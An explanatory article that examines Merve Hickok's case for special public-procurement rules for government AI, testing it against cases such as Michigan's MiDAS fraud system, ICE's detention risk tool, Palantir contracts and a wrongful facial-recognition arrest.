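# Merve Hickok on public procurement of AI systems by governments

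## Why does Merve Hickok treat buying AI as different from buying other software?

Public procurement is how governments specify, choose and contract for goods or services from outside suppliers. Governments have bought software this way for decades, and they now use the same process to buy artificial intelligence (AI), including programs that screen benefit claims, match faces or forecast where crimes will happen. Merve Hickok, who researches and campaigns on AI policy, argues that the ordinary process does not suit AI and that governments need purchasing rules written for it.

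Hickok was a senior leader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, responsible for recruitment technologies internationally. By her own account in *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), she left because she saw that such tools could reject candidates for reasons unrelated to the job. She founded the website AIethicist.org, lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan and is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. The first of her main writings on procurement, the paper *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (2022), already contains her basic argument. It appeared online in the journal *AI & Society* on 2 October 2022 as an "Open Forum" piece, and in print in June 2024. She followed it in 2024 with an essay, written with Evanna Hu, and then a book, *From Trustworthy AI Principles to Public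 Procurement Practices* (2024), which was published on 21 October and draws on interviews with more than 20 procurement professionals.

### How a government purchase runs

A purchase often starts with a request for information, in which an agency asks suppliers what they can offer, or a request for proposals, in which it invites them to bid. The procurement team then checks the supplier and its product against the agency's needs and awards a contract. Hickok calls this the normal scenario. In her better scenario, the agency must also publish an impact assessment, a documented study of how the product may affect people or the environment, before deciding whether to deploy it. People who may be affected can then raise concerns, and occasionally they stop the system altogether. In the optimum scenario, the public keeps a role after the purchase, for instance through a civilian board that oversees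 a police department.

Agencies could apply everything in this scheme to other purchases, for example by publishing impact assessments for a road or a payroll program. Hickok argues that AI needs separate rules because it weakens the checks the scheme relies on and makes mistakes more serious.

### The reasons for separate rules

Hickok starts from the point that people can rarely opt out of systems the government buys. A customer who dislikes a company's software can often go elsewhere, but someone who needs unemployment benefits, or who lives where police patrol by computer forecast, has little choice and no easy way to challenge the purchase. In Hickok's view, open procurement partly makes up for this, because the agency has to disclose information and answer questions, and civil society can use the answers to demand changes or an end to the system. But an agency can disclose only what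 it knows and holds, which is less when the system is complex and the vendor owns its workings. This limit on disclosure ties her argument to AI, since people can't opt out of a paper tax form either.

She adds that the harm usually affects people one at a time. A claimant who loses a benefit sees only that decision and cannot easily tell whether it is part of a pattern affecting a whole group.

Hickok also holds governments to a higher standard than companies. She writes that people accept a government's rules on the understanding that it will serve them, that its decisions will not be arbitrary, and that someone will answer for any harm and put it right. A vendor has no such agreement with the public. It wants to gain sales and market share and avoid liability. Because this argument depends on the buyer being a government, it would support strict rules for any software that helps decide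 what a citizen gets, not just AI.

A more technical worry is that an AI system, and the way an office uses it, can change after purchase. Some AI models go on learning from new data and from their users, so a system that passed a test at signing may behave differently a year later. Staff also adjust their expectations to what the program produces, and without training they may take its results as objective truth. An agency's priorities can shift too. It might buy a system to get benefits quickly to everyone eligible, and later use it to catch fraud or keep people out. Hickok's extreme example is predictive policing, in which software uses past police records to forecast crime. The forecasts alter where officers go and what data they collect, and in many places the records were biased to begin with. Continued learning applies only to some products, and the way an office uses a spreadsheet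 could also change over time, but spreadsheets don't usually recommend whom police should stop.

Governments have bought software for decades, but Hickok argues that AI differs in scale and speed. A human official reviews applications one by one, while a program applies its rules to thousands of them within minutes, so a bad rule, or one that ignores context when a case needs it, does far more damage before anyone notices. She also points to connectedness, predicting that as agencies adopt more systems, the output of one will become the input of another, until health, education, credit and court records work like one giant database and a single wrong entry follows a person through all of them. She offers no documented case of a chain that long.

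### Where design choices enter

Hickok summarizes part of this reasoning as "Values + Data + Algorithmic Models = Outcomes". This makes more sense as a claim about where people make choices before an agency runs the program on a real case than as a formula for calculation. The terms have no units, and they are not independent, since people's values also shape which data they collect.

Developers build values into an AI system when they decide, knowingly or not, whose experience it should treat as typical. Even careful developers can build a system that does something other than what they intended, a problem Hickok calls value misalignment. The data are records that people made about other people, and they carry old inequities. The model then optimises a mathematical function, so the automated decision leaves out anything that nobody can write as a formula. Fairness has several competing mathematical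 definitions, and a system sometimes cannot satisfy two of them at once, so somebody has to choose. A buyer who looks only at the model's accuracy score leaves most of these choices unexamined.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Her main example of scale is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched in 2013 to detect fraud. Hickok writes that private vendors built it at the state's request, that it wrongly accused more than 40,000 people, and that Michigan's auditor general later found 93 percent of the accusations false. Court and state documents support her general account but not all of her figures.

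According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what claimants had declared. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper, and those who did not answer were found by default to have committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant wrote that the error was not deliberate. The program recorded intent but had no way to establish it. It sent notices automatically, some to old addresses and some to online accounts that people had stopped opening once their benefits ended. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded repayment with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and could then intercept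 tax refunds and take money from wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, was billed $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Grant Bauserman was billed $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund before concluding that he had been entitled to his benefits and returning the money. Hickok writes that thousands of people lost their houses, went bankrupt or had their credit ruined. Only Hickok gives that count, though the federal case documents bankruptcy filings by three of the five named plaintiffs.

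The 93 percent came from a state review requested by a Michigan congressman, Sander Levin, not from the auditor general. Reviewers had looked at 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned 20,965 of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). The computer had decided these cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) shows that staff had been involved at some stage in the cases still waiting, so nobody could assume the same error rate for those. The auditor general had reported that only 8 percent of fraud findings survived appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016). Hickok probably conflated the two findings.

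The agency's review, completed in August 2017, is a better guide than either percentage. Staff reviewed 62,784 cases, excluding those already settled on appeal, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings. An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44 percent of those. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gave the same total.

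Those 44,000 are cases, though, while Hickok's "more than 40,000" are individuals. WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) gave a similar figure of as many as 40,000 claimants. But the agency counted 49,910 people behind all the fraud cases of the period, some with more than one case each. If reversals fell evenly among them, between 32,000 and 36,000 people were cleared, depending on how many earlier appeals succeeded. The agency, which had an obvious interest in saying so, also said that most of the reversals concerned people who had received money they were not entitled to, without intending fraud. Still, the 85 percent measures only false accusations of fraud, not false claims of overpayment.

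Even with the figures corrected, MiDAS is strong evidence for the argument about scale. A single rule about unanswered questionnaires produced fraud findings in bulk, often at night, without anyone looking at the file. It is also a small, real example of connectedness, since a fraud finding in one system triggered the seizure of a tax refund through another. The gap between the 85 and 44 percent reversal rates suggests that human review helped, although the agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator. A 44 percent reversal rate is still dreadful. The district court noted that staff could apply the same decision rules as the software, which is one likely reason the rate was so high. Automation multiplied the harm from a bad rule that would also have done harm if people had applied it.

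MiDAS is weaker evidence about AI in particular. The district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on fixed "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules, and did not learn from its data. Hickok's paper covers "AI and algorithmic decision-making systems", so the example falls within her subject, but it cannot support her claims about models that change after purchase or that even their developers do not understand. MiDAS was dangerous because Michigan let it decide on its own whether people had committed fraud, and purchasing rules that applied only to machine learning would not have covered it.

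Her formula fits the case well, but the result is slightly awkward for an argument centred on vendors, because the buyer made the worst choices itself. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, made a choice of values when it advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too punitive. CSG also made a recommendation about data, which was to spread a claimant's reported earnings evenly over time when better information was missing. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice attributing exactly $733.45 in wages to her for every week from April to June 2014. The agency wrote the logic trees that served as the model, and FAST Enterprises, a software company, only coded them. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but the agency automated the decisions anyway. The court let the claim against both companies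 go forward, holding that the plaintiffs' injuries were "fairly traceable" to them, which is a lower standard than legal responsibility. Hickok allows for bad choices by the buyer when she warns that systems built in-house raise most of the same problems and need the same documentation.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman filed suit. In the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (on FindLaw), an appeals court granted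 two agency supervisors immunity in June 2023 because the state had sent the remaining plaintiffs notices and offered them appeals before taking any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful.

### What the paper rests on

Hickok's slip over the 93 percent is the kind of error that can come from relying on secondary sources, as her paper largely does. She reviewed academic research, policy documents, civil society reports, journalism and court texts, but collected no new dataset. She also drew on private discussions with "numerous" practitioners and advocates, which readers can't check.

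She acknowledges several limits. Agencies withhold details of enforcement systems, sometimes for good reason, since people could use those details to game the rules. Vendors invoke trade secrets or fear a backlash from their employees. Even full access might not explain a particular decision, because with some machine-learning systems even an expert cannot trace or reproduce it. Official statements about a purchase also tend to leave out incentives, such as pressure on procurement staff to finish due diligence quickly and cheaply. She drew her cases mostly from known failures, which she does not list as a limit. She does not compare them with AI purchases that went well or conventional software projects that went badly, so the paper can explain how a purchase like Michigan's goes wrong but does not estimate how often such purchases fail.

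## What goes wrong, in her account, when a government buys AI from a vendor?

Hickok argues that when a purchased system harms someone, it can be very hard to hold anyone accountable. She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described "many hands" as a barrier to accountability, meaning that so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody can easily trace a failure to one of them. Hickok sees this problem at three layers in government AI, often at once.

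One layer is government itself, where federal, state and city bodies buy for their own reasons from their own budgets, and two police forces may use different products or set them up differently. Hickok cites a count of 157 AI tools in 64 US federal bodies as of 2020, but doubts it because there was no single public register and no agreed definition of AI. Even one city's police force, she writes, may not know every system its departments use. Another layer is the chain of people who collect the data, build the model, secure the servers and maintain the product, any of whom may have made the choice that caused the harm. The last is the complexity of the system, which can leave even its developers unable to explain a result.

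Hickok complains that a government that buys an AI system often cannot examine it. Split budgets and long supply chains would also complicate an inquiry into a collapsed bridge, but engineers can at least examine a bridge.

### What keeps the buyer and the public from looking inside

The most obvious obstacle is trade secrecy. Hickok writes that unless a regulation or contract requires disclosure, a vendor has no incentive to share its code or design decisions, and outsiders cannot check whether the system is accurate.

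The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, but it exempts "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that is confidential. Hickok warns that agencies could use this exemption to withhold datasets inside a vendor's product too, though she gives no example of an agency doing so.

Hickok's third obstacle is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US federal purchases. It gives the government broad rights in data, including "form, fit, and function data", which roughly means a description of what a product does and how it works with other products. For software, Hickok notes, the regulation "specifically excludes the source code, algorithms, processes, formulas, and flow charts". An agency can therefore receive a full account of what a program is for without any means of checking how it works. Under the 2022 text she quotes,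 she says, agencies could still require disclosure in a contract. The government began overhauling the regulation in 2025, so the current wording may differ.

Even full disclosure would help only a buyer who could understand it. Agencies often turn to AI because they are short of money and skilled staff, and the same shortage leaves them unable to question what the vendor offers.

A study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, described in Mulligan and Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* (2019), is better evidence of this opacity than Hickok's individual cases. Brauneis and Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. In most cases the agencies' documents showed that they did not have the algorithm themselves. Most agencies also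 had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how anyone would judge its success, and a vendor's trade secrets don't explain those gaps.

### How purchases escape scrutiny

All this assumes that somebody does a review. Hickok describes four deals made with little or no public scrutiny, all involving Palantir, a US data-analysis software company. Her account is as of 2022 and relies on press reports and, for one deal, a European Parliament document.

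During the emergency of March 2020, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) hired Palantir for £1, without competing bids, to help build a store of Covid-19 data. It used a fast-track system for minor contracts that did not require it to publish a tender. The contract came to light only after privacy activists asked questions. Although the contract was treated as minor, Palantir was already running part of the project when the trial period ended and the NHS extended the deal for £23.5 million.

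Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system for free, under an arrangement with the mayor that many officials knew nothing about. A purchase would normally have required public debate and the city council's approval, but the gift never went to the council. Hickok argues that vendors benefit from such gifts because they can collect data, train their models, gain a customer to show to other buyers, and make an office dependent on a product it hadn't asked for.

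The Greek government also paid nothing for Palantir's help in managing the pandemic, and it gave the company access to large amounts of health data. It did not enter the agreement in the public procurement register, so outsiders had no record there to ask about, and it did not carry out the data impact assessment that the law required.

In 2012 Europol, the European Union's police agency, signed an agreement with Capgemini, a French company, for a new analysis system, and Capgemini subcontracted the work to Palantir. Because of the subcontract, a reader of a public notice naming Capgemini would have learned little about whose software the police were using. Europol later had trouble with Palantir's software, Gotham, and considered suing, but could not fully disentangle itself.

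Agencies can also buy information that they would find harder to collect themselves. Hickok writes that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought records from data brokers, location data from cars and subscriber data from utility companies. She argues that fewer rules apply because the agency did not gather the data itself.

Hickok's cases convincingly support her argument about process, but they are weaker evidence of harm. She does not show that any of the four Palantir systems injured a particular person, and the NHS and Greek deals, as she describes them, were more about pooling data than deciding anyone's case. She says that Palantir is "by no means the only example", but we can't tell how most vendors behave from four deals with one unusually well-connected company. Still, researchers writing in Tech Policy Press have noticed the same loophole, and ask how local governments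 can review AI proposals that "may bypass the conventional solicitation process".

### Accountability and the ID.me contract

Hickok uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability to explain what is missing when a government buys AI from a vendor. The definition has five parts: an actor, a forum that can judge the actor, a relationship between the two, the actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct, and the possibility of consequences.

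The definition helps identify what was wrong with a contract Hickok discusses separately. In 2021 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, signed an $86 million deal with ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities. Taxpayers had to send a selfie, which software would use to confirm who they were. If the software failed to recognise someone, the actors would be easy to name, since the IRS chose the service and ID.me ran it. Accountability could work quite well between the two, because the IRS could demand explanations and end the contract. But the taxpayer is not a party to that contract, and ID.me owes its explanations to the IRS. The taxpayer can complain to the IRS, which does answer to the public, but the IRS can explain only as much as it knows about the software. The duty to explain therefore fails at least for the taxpayer, who most needs the explanation.

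The IRS backed away from ID.me because advocacy groups and legislators objected, not because of the contract. Hickok writes in one place that the agency limited its use of ID.me and in another that it put the arrangement on hold. The company kept its contracts with other government bodies, including those that used it to verify unemployment claims.

Her evidence that the software might treat people unequally is weaker than it appears. She cites a 2019 finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, that false positives can be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The finding is about face recognition software in general, not ID.me's product. Also, a false positive means the software matches two different people, which would help an impostor get in. Wrongly locking out a taxpayer is a false negative, and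 she gives no figure for those. Her other worry, which does not depend on error rates, is that if thieves steal ID.me's records, people cannot change their faces the way they change a password.

### Procurement as policy

Mulligan and Bamberger, two scholars at Berkeley, explain why the public had so little say. They argue that design choices like those in Hickok's formula amount to policy. For example, a fraud detector tuned to catch more cheats will usually accuse more honest people too, and a government that leaves that balance to the vendor is letting the vendor make policy.

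According to Mulligan and Bamberger, procurement rules protect things like price, fair bidding and competition, and generally let only losing bidders challenge a contract. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to publish many proposed rules and take public comments, but it exempts contracts. An agency that buys software containing a scoring formula might therefore never have to discuss the formula, even though it would have to defend the same formula in public if it wrote it into a regulation.

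Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. A defendant named Loomis challenged it, partly over its use of gender, and lost in the state's supreme court. When he asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government's lawyer conceded in 2017 that using gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question", but argued that this was the wrong case for settling it because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Wisconsin said the program compared defendants with a group of their own gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about this, and concluded that it had left the decision to the vendor.

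They want agencies to adopt such systems as they would adopt a policy, with expert advice, stated reasons and public participation. Hickok quotes them at length and largely shares their view. COMPAS fits it very well, but MiDAS does not, since the Michigan agency wrote the decision rules itself. The argument about hidden policy choices also applies when there is no vendor, because a government's own programmers make the same choices.

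### A system the government built itself

Hickok accepts this and gives the example of *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit over software that ICE uses when deciding whether to detain the people it arrests. The software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, is meant to measure whether someone is likely to flee or endanger the public, and then recommend detention or release. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), ICE developed the tool, which the office found "not effective in determining which aliens to release". Contractors may have helped, but when Griffith (2018), in *Contracts related to development of the Risk Classification Assessment instrument*, asked ICE for any such contracts, ICE replied by asking for the contract numbers and released no documents.

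The plaintiffs sued ICE's New York office in February 2020. Judge Alvin Hellerstein set out their allegations in his *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020). At first the tool could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. ICE allegedly removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, so detention was the only substantive recommendation left.

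David Hausman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs. Before 6 June 2017 the New York office released about 16 percent of people and set bond for another 13 percent. From then until September 2019 it released under 2 percent and set bond for almost nobody. Even among people the tool rated as a low risk on both counts, the share detained without bond rose from 53 percent to more than 96 percent.

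ICE denied having a no-release policy. One of its officials said officers considered each case and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges. That might explain a high overall detention rate, but it does not easily explain the jump among low-risk people. Hellerstein made a preliminary finding of a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed. ICE never argued that such a policy would be legal.

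The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE's New York office departed from the algorithm's recommendations less than 1 percent of the time after 2017, but this is poor evidence that officers trusted it. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) suggests that officers' existing practices shaped the tool more than the tool shaped their decisions. When ICE introduced it, the agency told supervisors that they could override it to follow local detention policy. ICE then changed the scores and thresholds to fit what officers were already doing, so that supervisors would override the tool less often.

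ICE was also as secretive as any vendor. Koulish first requested records about the tool in 2011. When he, Evans and others asked for its scoring method in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had no such records. Getting them took a lawsuit, a settlement and more than six years in all. Even then, Evans and Koulish received nothing showing the evidence behind the choice of risk factors. The department also did not show the tool's results to the immigration judges who reviewed detention decisions. Responsibility can be unclear even within a single agency. The office that oversaw the risk assessment process disbanded in January 2017, and ICE gave nobody else the job, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*.

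Hickok overstates when she writes that the detainees had no chance of recourse, because they could ask an immigration judge for bond. The plaintiffs themselves put the success rate at about 40 percent, though people could spend weeks or months in jail before a meaningful hearing. She was also too hopeful in writing that a settlement in March 2022 secured the right to a fair assessment for everyone ICE arrests in New York. From then until February 2025, the office released people in only 0.8 percent of cases and set bond in 0.4 percent, according to figures City Limits reported from Hellerstein's August 2025 order. He ordered ICE to comply and, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, an account from the winning side, extended court monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to do so.

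### How much of the harm comes from vendors

The ICE case is evidence against any theory that puts most of the blame on vendors. It involved secrecy, dubious design choices and weak accountability, and a vendor's trade secrets explain none of them. The agency wanted to detain people, and it kept detaining nearly everyone after promising a court that it would consider each case. MiDAS is also evidence against such a theory, although private companies worked on it.

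Vendors do add some problems, though. Evans and Koulish eventually got the scoring method because the government had it. Most agencies in the records study had no algorithm to hand over, so even a successful lawsuit against them might have produced very little. Europol's trouble in leaving Palantir is also at least partly a vendor problem, and so is a company's interest in creating demand for its own product. On this evidence, buying from a vendor makes a bad system harder to inspect and get rid of, but there is much less evidence that it makes the system bad in the first place.

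Hickok also uses a Dutch example here, but it merges two systems. She writes that SyRI, a program for detecting welfare fraud, led the authorities to reclaim benefits from innocent families and forced the Dutch government to resign. SyRI combined records from several public bodies. The tax authority used a separate risk model for childcare benefits, and the scandal over those benefits brought down the government. Hickok cites a Hague court ruling about SyRI, which the judges found "insufficiently clear and verifiable" to justify its intrusion on privacy, and a parliamentary report about childcare benefits. The harm to families was real, and Hickok reports that the reclaimed payments pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. But that harm isn't evidence about SyRI, and the court didn't rule on the tax authority's model.

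Hickok worked mostly from known failures, so two broader studies give a better idea of how common such problems are. Brauneis and Goodman got a full answer from only one of 42 agencies. In a 2022 audit that Hickok cites, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of nine government algorithms did not meet basic requirements, which exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and poor control over the programs' performance. Both studies are small, and they measure disclosure and controls rather than how many people the systems harmed.

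## What safeguards does she recommend, and what stands against them?

Hickok wants agencies to do more work before they buy AI systems, and vendors to tell them more. At the end of her 2022 paper, she recommends that an agency first establish whether AI is the right solution. She worries that officials will pick the part of a social problem that produces data, buy software for it and leave the causes unaddressed. She wants officials from several disciplines to decide whether to use AI with the communities the system would affect, and she wants agencies to remove whatever keeps those communities from taking part.

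Hickok would make impact assessments compulsory for any system that would help decide someone's liberty, rights or access to public resources. The Dutch parliament passed a similar motion in April 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. It called for public bodies to carry out a human rights assessment before using an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to publish the assessment where possible.

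She would also change procurement regulations so that developers must share details of their data, design choices and optimisation methods when an agency asks. The same duties would apply to systems an agency builds itself, and her guidelines would also cover the devices, purchased data and cloud hosting that support the software. She includes hosting because a handful of companies own it, and she fears that some will become too big for governments to drop.

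Her most demanding recommendation is that an agency have capable staff before it decides to buy an AI system. Her other recommendations depend on this one, since somebody has to interpret what the vendor discloses. But applied strictly, the rule would stop many short-staffed agencies from buying AI systems at all. Hickok might welcome that for high-stakes systems, but she doesn't estimate what the staff would cost or say what a small town should do.

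### The 2024 framework

Two years later Hickok and Evanna Hu, who had advised on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, turned these ideas into a procedure. In *Don’t Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, an essay in the spring 2024 number of *Issues in Science and Technology*, they set out four steps:

1. Justify the purchase, with evidence that the system outperforms other methods and works in the setting where the agency will use it.
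2. Assess the system's assumptions and design choices, and their likely effects on communities.
3. Mitigate any harm the assessment predicts. If that is impossible, do not buy.
4. Make sure the system is transparent enough for people to contest its results, including in court.

They add four requirements for the procurement process as a whole. One is a ban on systems based on scientifically invalid premises, and they count emotion recognition, predictive policing and software that categorizes people by their bodies among these. Vendors would have to support their claims with peer-reviewed research, since procurement staff can't be expected to judge those claims without help. This would help against products with no scientific basis, but less with ordinary products, because a published study of a method doesn't show that a vendor's current version works in a particular office.

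Another requirement is meaningful transparency, which they compare to food nutrition labels. Vendors would describe their training data, explain why they chose a model and its performance measures, and publish how they tested it and what they found. They would not have to hand over source code. This is softer than Hickok's 2022 position that algorithms behind serious decisions must not be secret or uninterpretable, but it is probably more useful, since few buyers could learn much from the code. A plain account of design choices would have answered the question of how COMPAS, the Wisconsin sentencing tool, treated gender.

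Every major purchase would also need a human rights assessment that combines the vendor's analysis, the agency's knowledge of its field and the views of outsiders. Hickok and Hu recommend a Dutch government template that covers a system's aims, data, algorithm and use, and its effect on fundamental rights. They want agencies to give the assessment as much weight as other major criteria when comparing bids. They also ask for continuing review, perhaps at each contract renewal, because once a system is running, staff concentrate on maintaining it and stop questioning it.

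Hickok interviewed procurement professionals in several countries for her 2024 book, which gives her advice a broader base of practical experience. According to its publisher, the book offers policy and process recommendations and examples of emerging good practice, and stresses that officials need to be able to validate vendors' claims independently. The publisher's summary does not include what the interviewees said.

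### Why the checks come before the contract

Hickok and Hu insist that transparency and assessment must come before an agency awards the contract. While the agency is still specifying the work, vendors are competing for it, and the agency can demand documents or walk away. After the award, the agency has spent money and may find it hard to stop using the system or end the contract. So they wanted the White House budget office to go beyond its draft rules, which let agencies delay some checks until shortly before they used a system.

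Early checks are limited because an agency knows least about a product before using it. Some harms appear only when staff apply the system to real cases, which is presumably why the framework also includes continuing review. But a review at renewal is useful only if the agency can still stop using the product, so the original contract has to make that possible.

### Randal Reid's arrest

The essay opens with Hickok and Hu's account of a wrongful arrest. In November 2022, police in DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped Randal Reid, a 28-year-old Black man who was driving to his mother's house for Thanksgiving dinner. They arrested him for a theft of designer purses in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, where he had never been. The sheriff's office there had run surveillance footage through commercial facial recognition software, which misidentified him. Reid spent a week in jail and paid thousands of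 dollars for lawyers and other costs before the office acknowledged its mistake. As far as Hickok and Hu know, the office had bought the software from Clearview AI without assessing its performance or potential for harm. The office did not answer the magazine's questions about this.

Hickok and Hu do not apply their steps to this purchase, but it is a good test of those steps. To justify it, the sheriff's office would have needed evidence that the software worked on the kind of footage it had, not just a high overall accuracy score. Without that evidence, the purchase would have ended there. But detectives who had an image of a face and no name could reasonably argue that they had no better method, so a vendor with decent test results might have passed.

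The assessment would then have covered where the photographs came from, how often the software named the wrong person and what detectives did with a match. The source of the photographs might have been a reason to stop, since Hickok's 2022 paper notes that several countries had found Clearview's system illegal. Consultation would probably have missed Reid, though, because he was in Georgia and had no reason to attend a meeting in Louisiana. The essay points out that 36 percent of Jefferson Parish's population is non-white, but the software put at risk anyone whose picture it could search, including people outside the parish.

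Mitigation is the step most likely to have prevented the arrest. The office could have adopted a rule that a match is only a lead, and that detectives need independent evidence before they seek an arrest. Checking whether Reid had ever been to Louisiana might have cleared him. Under Hickok and Hu's framework, the office could have bought the software only with that rule or something equally protective. Detectives would still have had to follow the rule, which no purchasing process can guarantee. The right to contest a result would have come too late to prevent the arrest, but it could have shortened Reid's time in jail, because he needed legal help even to learn that software had identified him.

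A more basic problem is that Hickok and Hu propose federal rules, which do not govern a Louisiana sheriff's purchases. They expect the rules to spread because federal grants carry purchasing conditions, states copy federal practice and vendors design products for both markets. That is plausible, but they do not say whether federal money paid for this software. Their framework would have helped Reid only if the sheriff's office had been required to follow it or had chosen to.

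The essay also supports the case with the wrong statistic. It cites a 2018 study in which error rates were more than 30 percent higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, but Reid is not a woman. The study's title in Hickok's 2022 reference list also shows that it tested "commercial gender classification", software that labels a face male or female, which is a different task from finding one person among many. The government laboratory finding about false positives that Hickok used against ID.me fits much better because Reid was misidentified by a false positive, although that finding does not measure Clearview's product either.

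### Burden, cost and China

Hickok and Hu expect critics to say that strict requirements would complicate an already burdensome process and drive companies away. They reply that successful businesses would hardly leave such a big market. This is likely true of companies that depend on government work, but less certain for others. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, discussed different rules proposed that year by the General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for the civilian US government. She noted that federal contracts bring leading AI companies only a small fraction of their revenue. She also expected those rules to burden small and medium-sized vendors most, since large ones have whole divisions for government sales. If the same happened under Hickok's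 rules, agencies would become more dependent on a few big suppliers, which Hickok wants to avoid. The reply also leaves out the burden on agencies, whose staff would have to read all the new documents.

The other objection is that human rights requirements would make American systems more expensive and slower to adopt, which would help China sell AI to less conscientious governments. Hickok and Hu answer that nobody would design passenger planes without seatbelts or pressurised air just because it was simpler and more efficient. The analogy holds only if their safeguards work as well as seatbelts, which they have not shown. They do not mention that rules about what US agencies buy do not stop an American company from selling a cheaper version abroad without the paperwork, which makes the objection weak anyway.

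### Whether a buyer can regulate

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who focuses on the United Kingdom, has a more fundamental doubt about whether procurement can make public AI responsible, though he is not replying to Hickok. He calls the belief that it can a "regulatory hallucination". According to Orla Lynskey's 2024 Jotwell review of his article, he thinks this belief depends on two false assumptions.

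A procurement office is poorly placed to police both the vendor and the department that wants the system, because in practice it works for the department, often inside the same organisation, and has little power to refuse. The government also doesn't fully control the rules that the vendor follows. Official principles such as fairness are too vague to put straight into a contract, so buyers fall back on industry standards or let the vendor decide what the principle means. He would create an independent regulator with the power to set mandatory requirements and to authorise each system before a public body uses it.

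Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* makes a similar case by comparing AI with toys. A school that buys toys does not test the paint, because other bodies set the standards and certify the product. Nobody has settled equivalent standards for AI, and they would be harder to write. A laboratory can find a paint safe without knowing which toy it will cover, but the risk of an AI system depends on its use. Hickok's call for third-party testing faces the same difficulty, because buyers would also need a way to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

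Hickok partly agrees. She and Hu call robust regulation "unquestionably important" and say governments can use procurement both before and after such regulation is in place. But their framework still relies on agencies to assess their own purchases and give them up if the harm is too great. Agencies like ICE, which removed the release option from its own detention software, would be the least willing to do this. Publishing the assessments would help outsiders object, but someone would need the power to act on their objections. Sanchez-Graells has the better argument for high-stakes systems. However, the regulator he proposes would take years to create, and agencies are buying now, so it makes little sense to treat the two proposals as alternatives.

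### What city buyers can get from vendors

In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues show how such rules might fare in practice. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and studied the cities' policies and contract templates. They found participants through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. They did not interview vendors or residents.

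They found that AI purchases often do not go through a competitive process. Staff can buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, use free ones, accept donations or "piggyback" on another government's contract. One city let departments make purchases below a certain price with almost no oversight, while another required a contract and a central review even for gifts. Vendors also added AI features to products that cities already owned. The study does not estimate what share of AI arrives by these routes, and could not have done so from 19 interviews. It does show that Hickok's checks would miss a good deal of AI if they applied only to formal bids. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. Her checks seem better placed there than in the bidding process alone.

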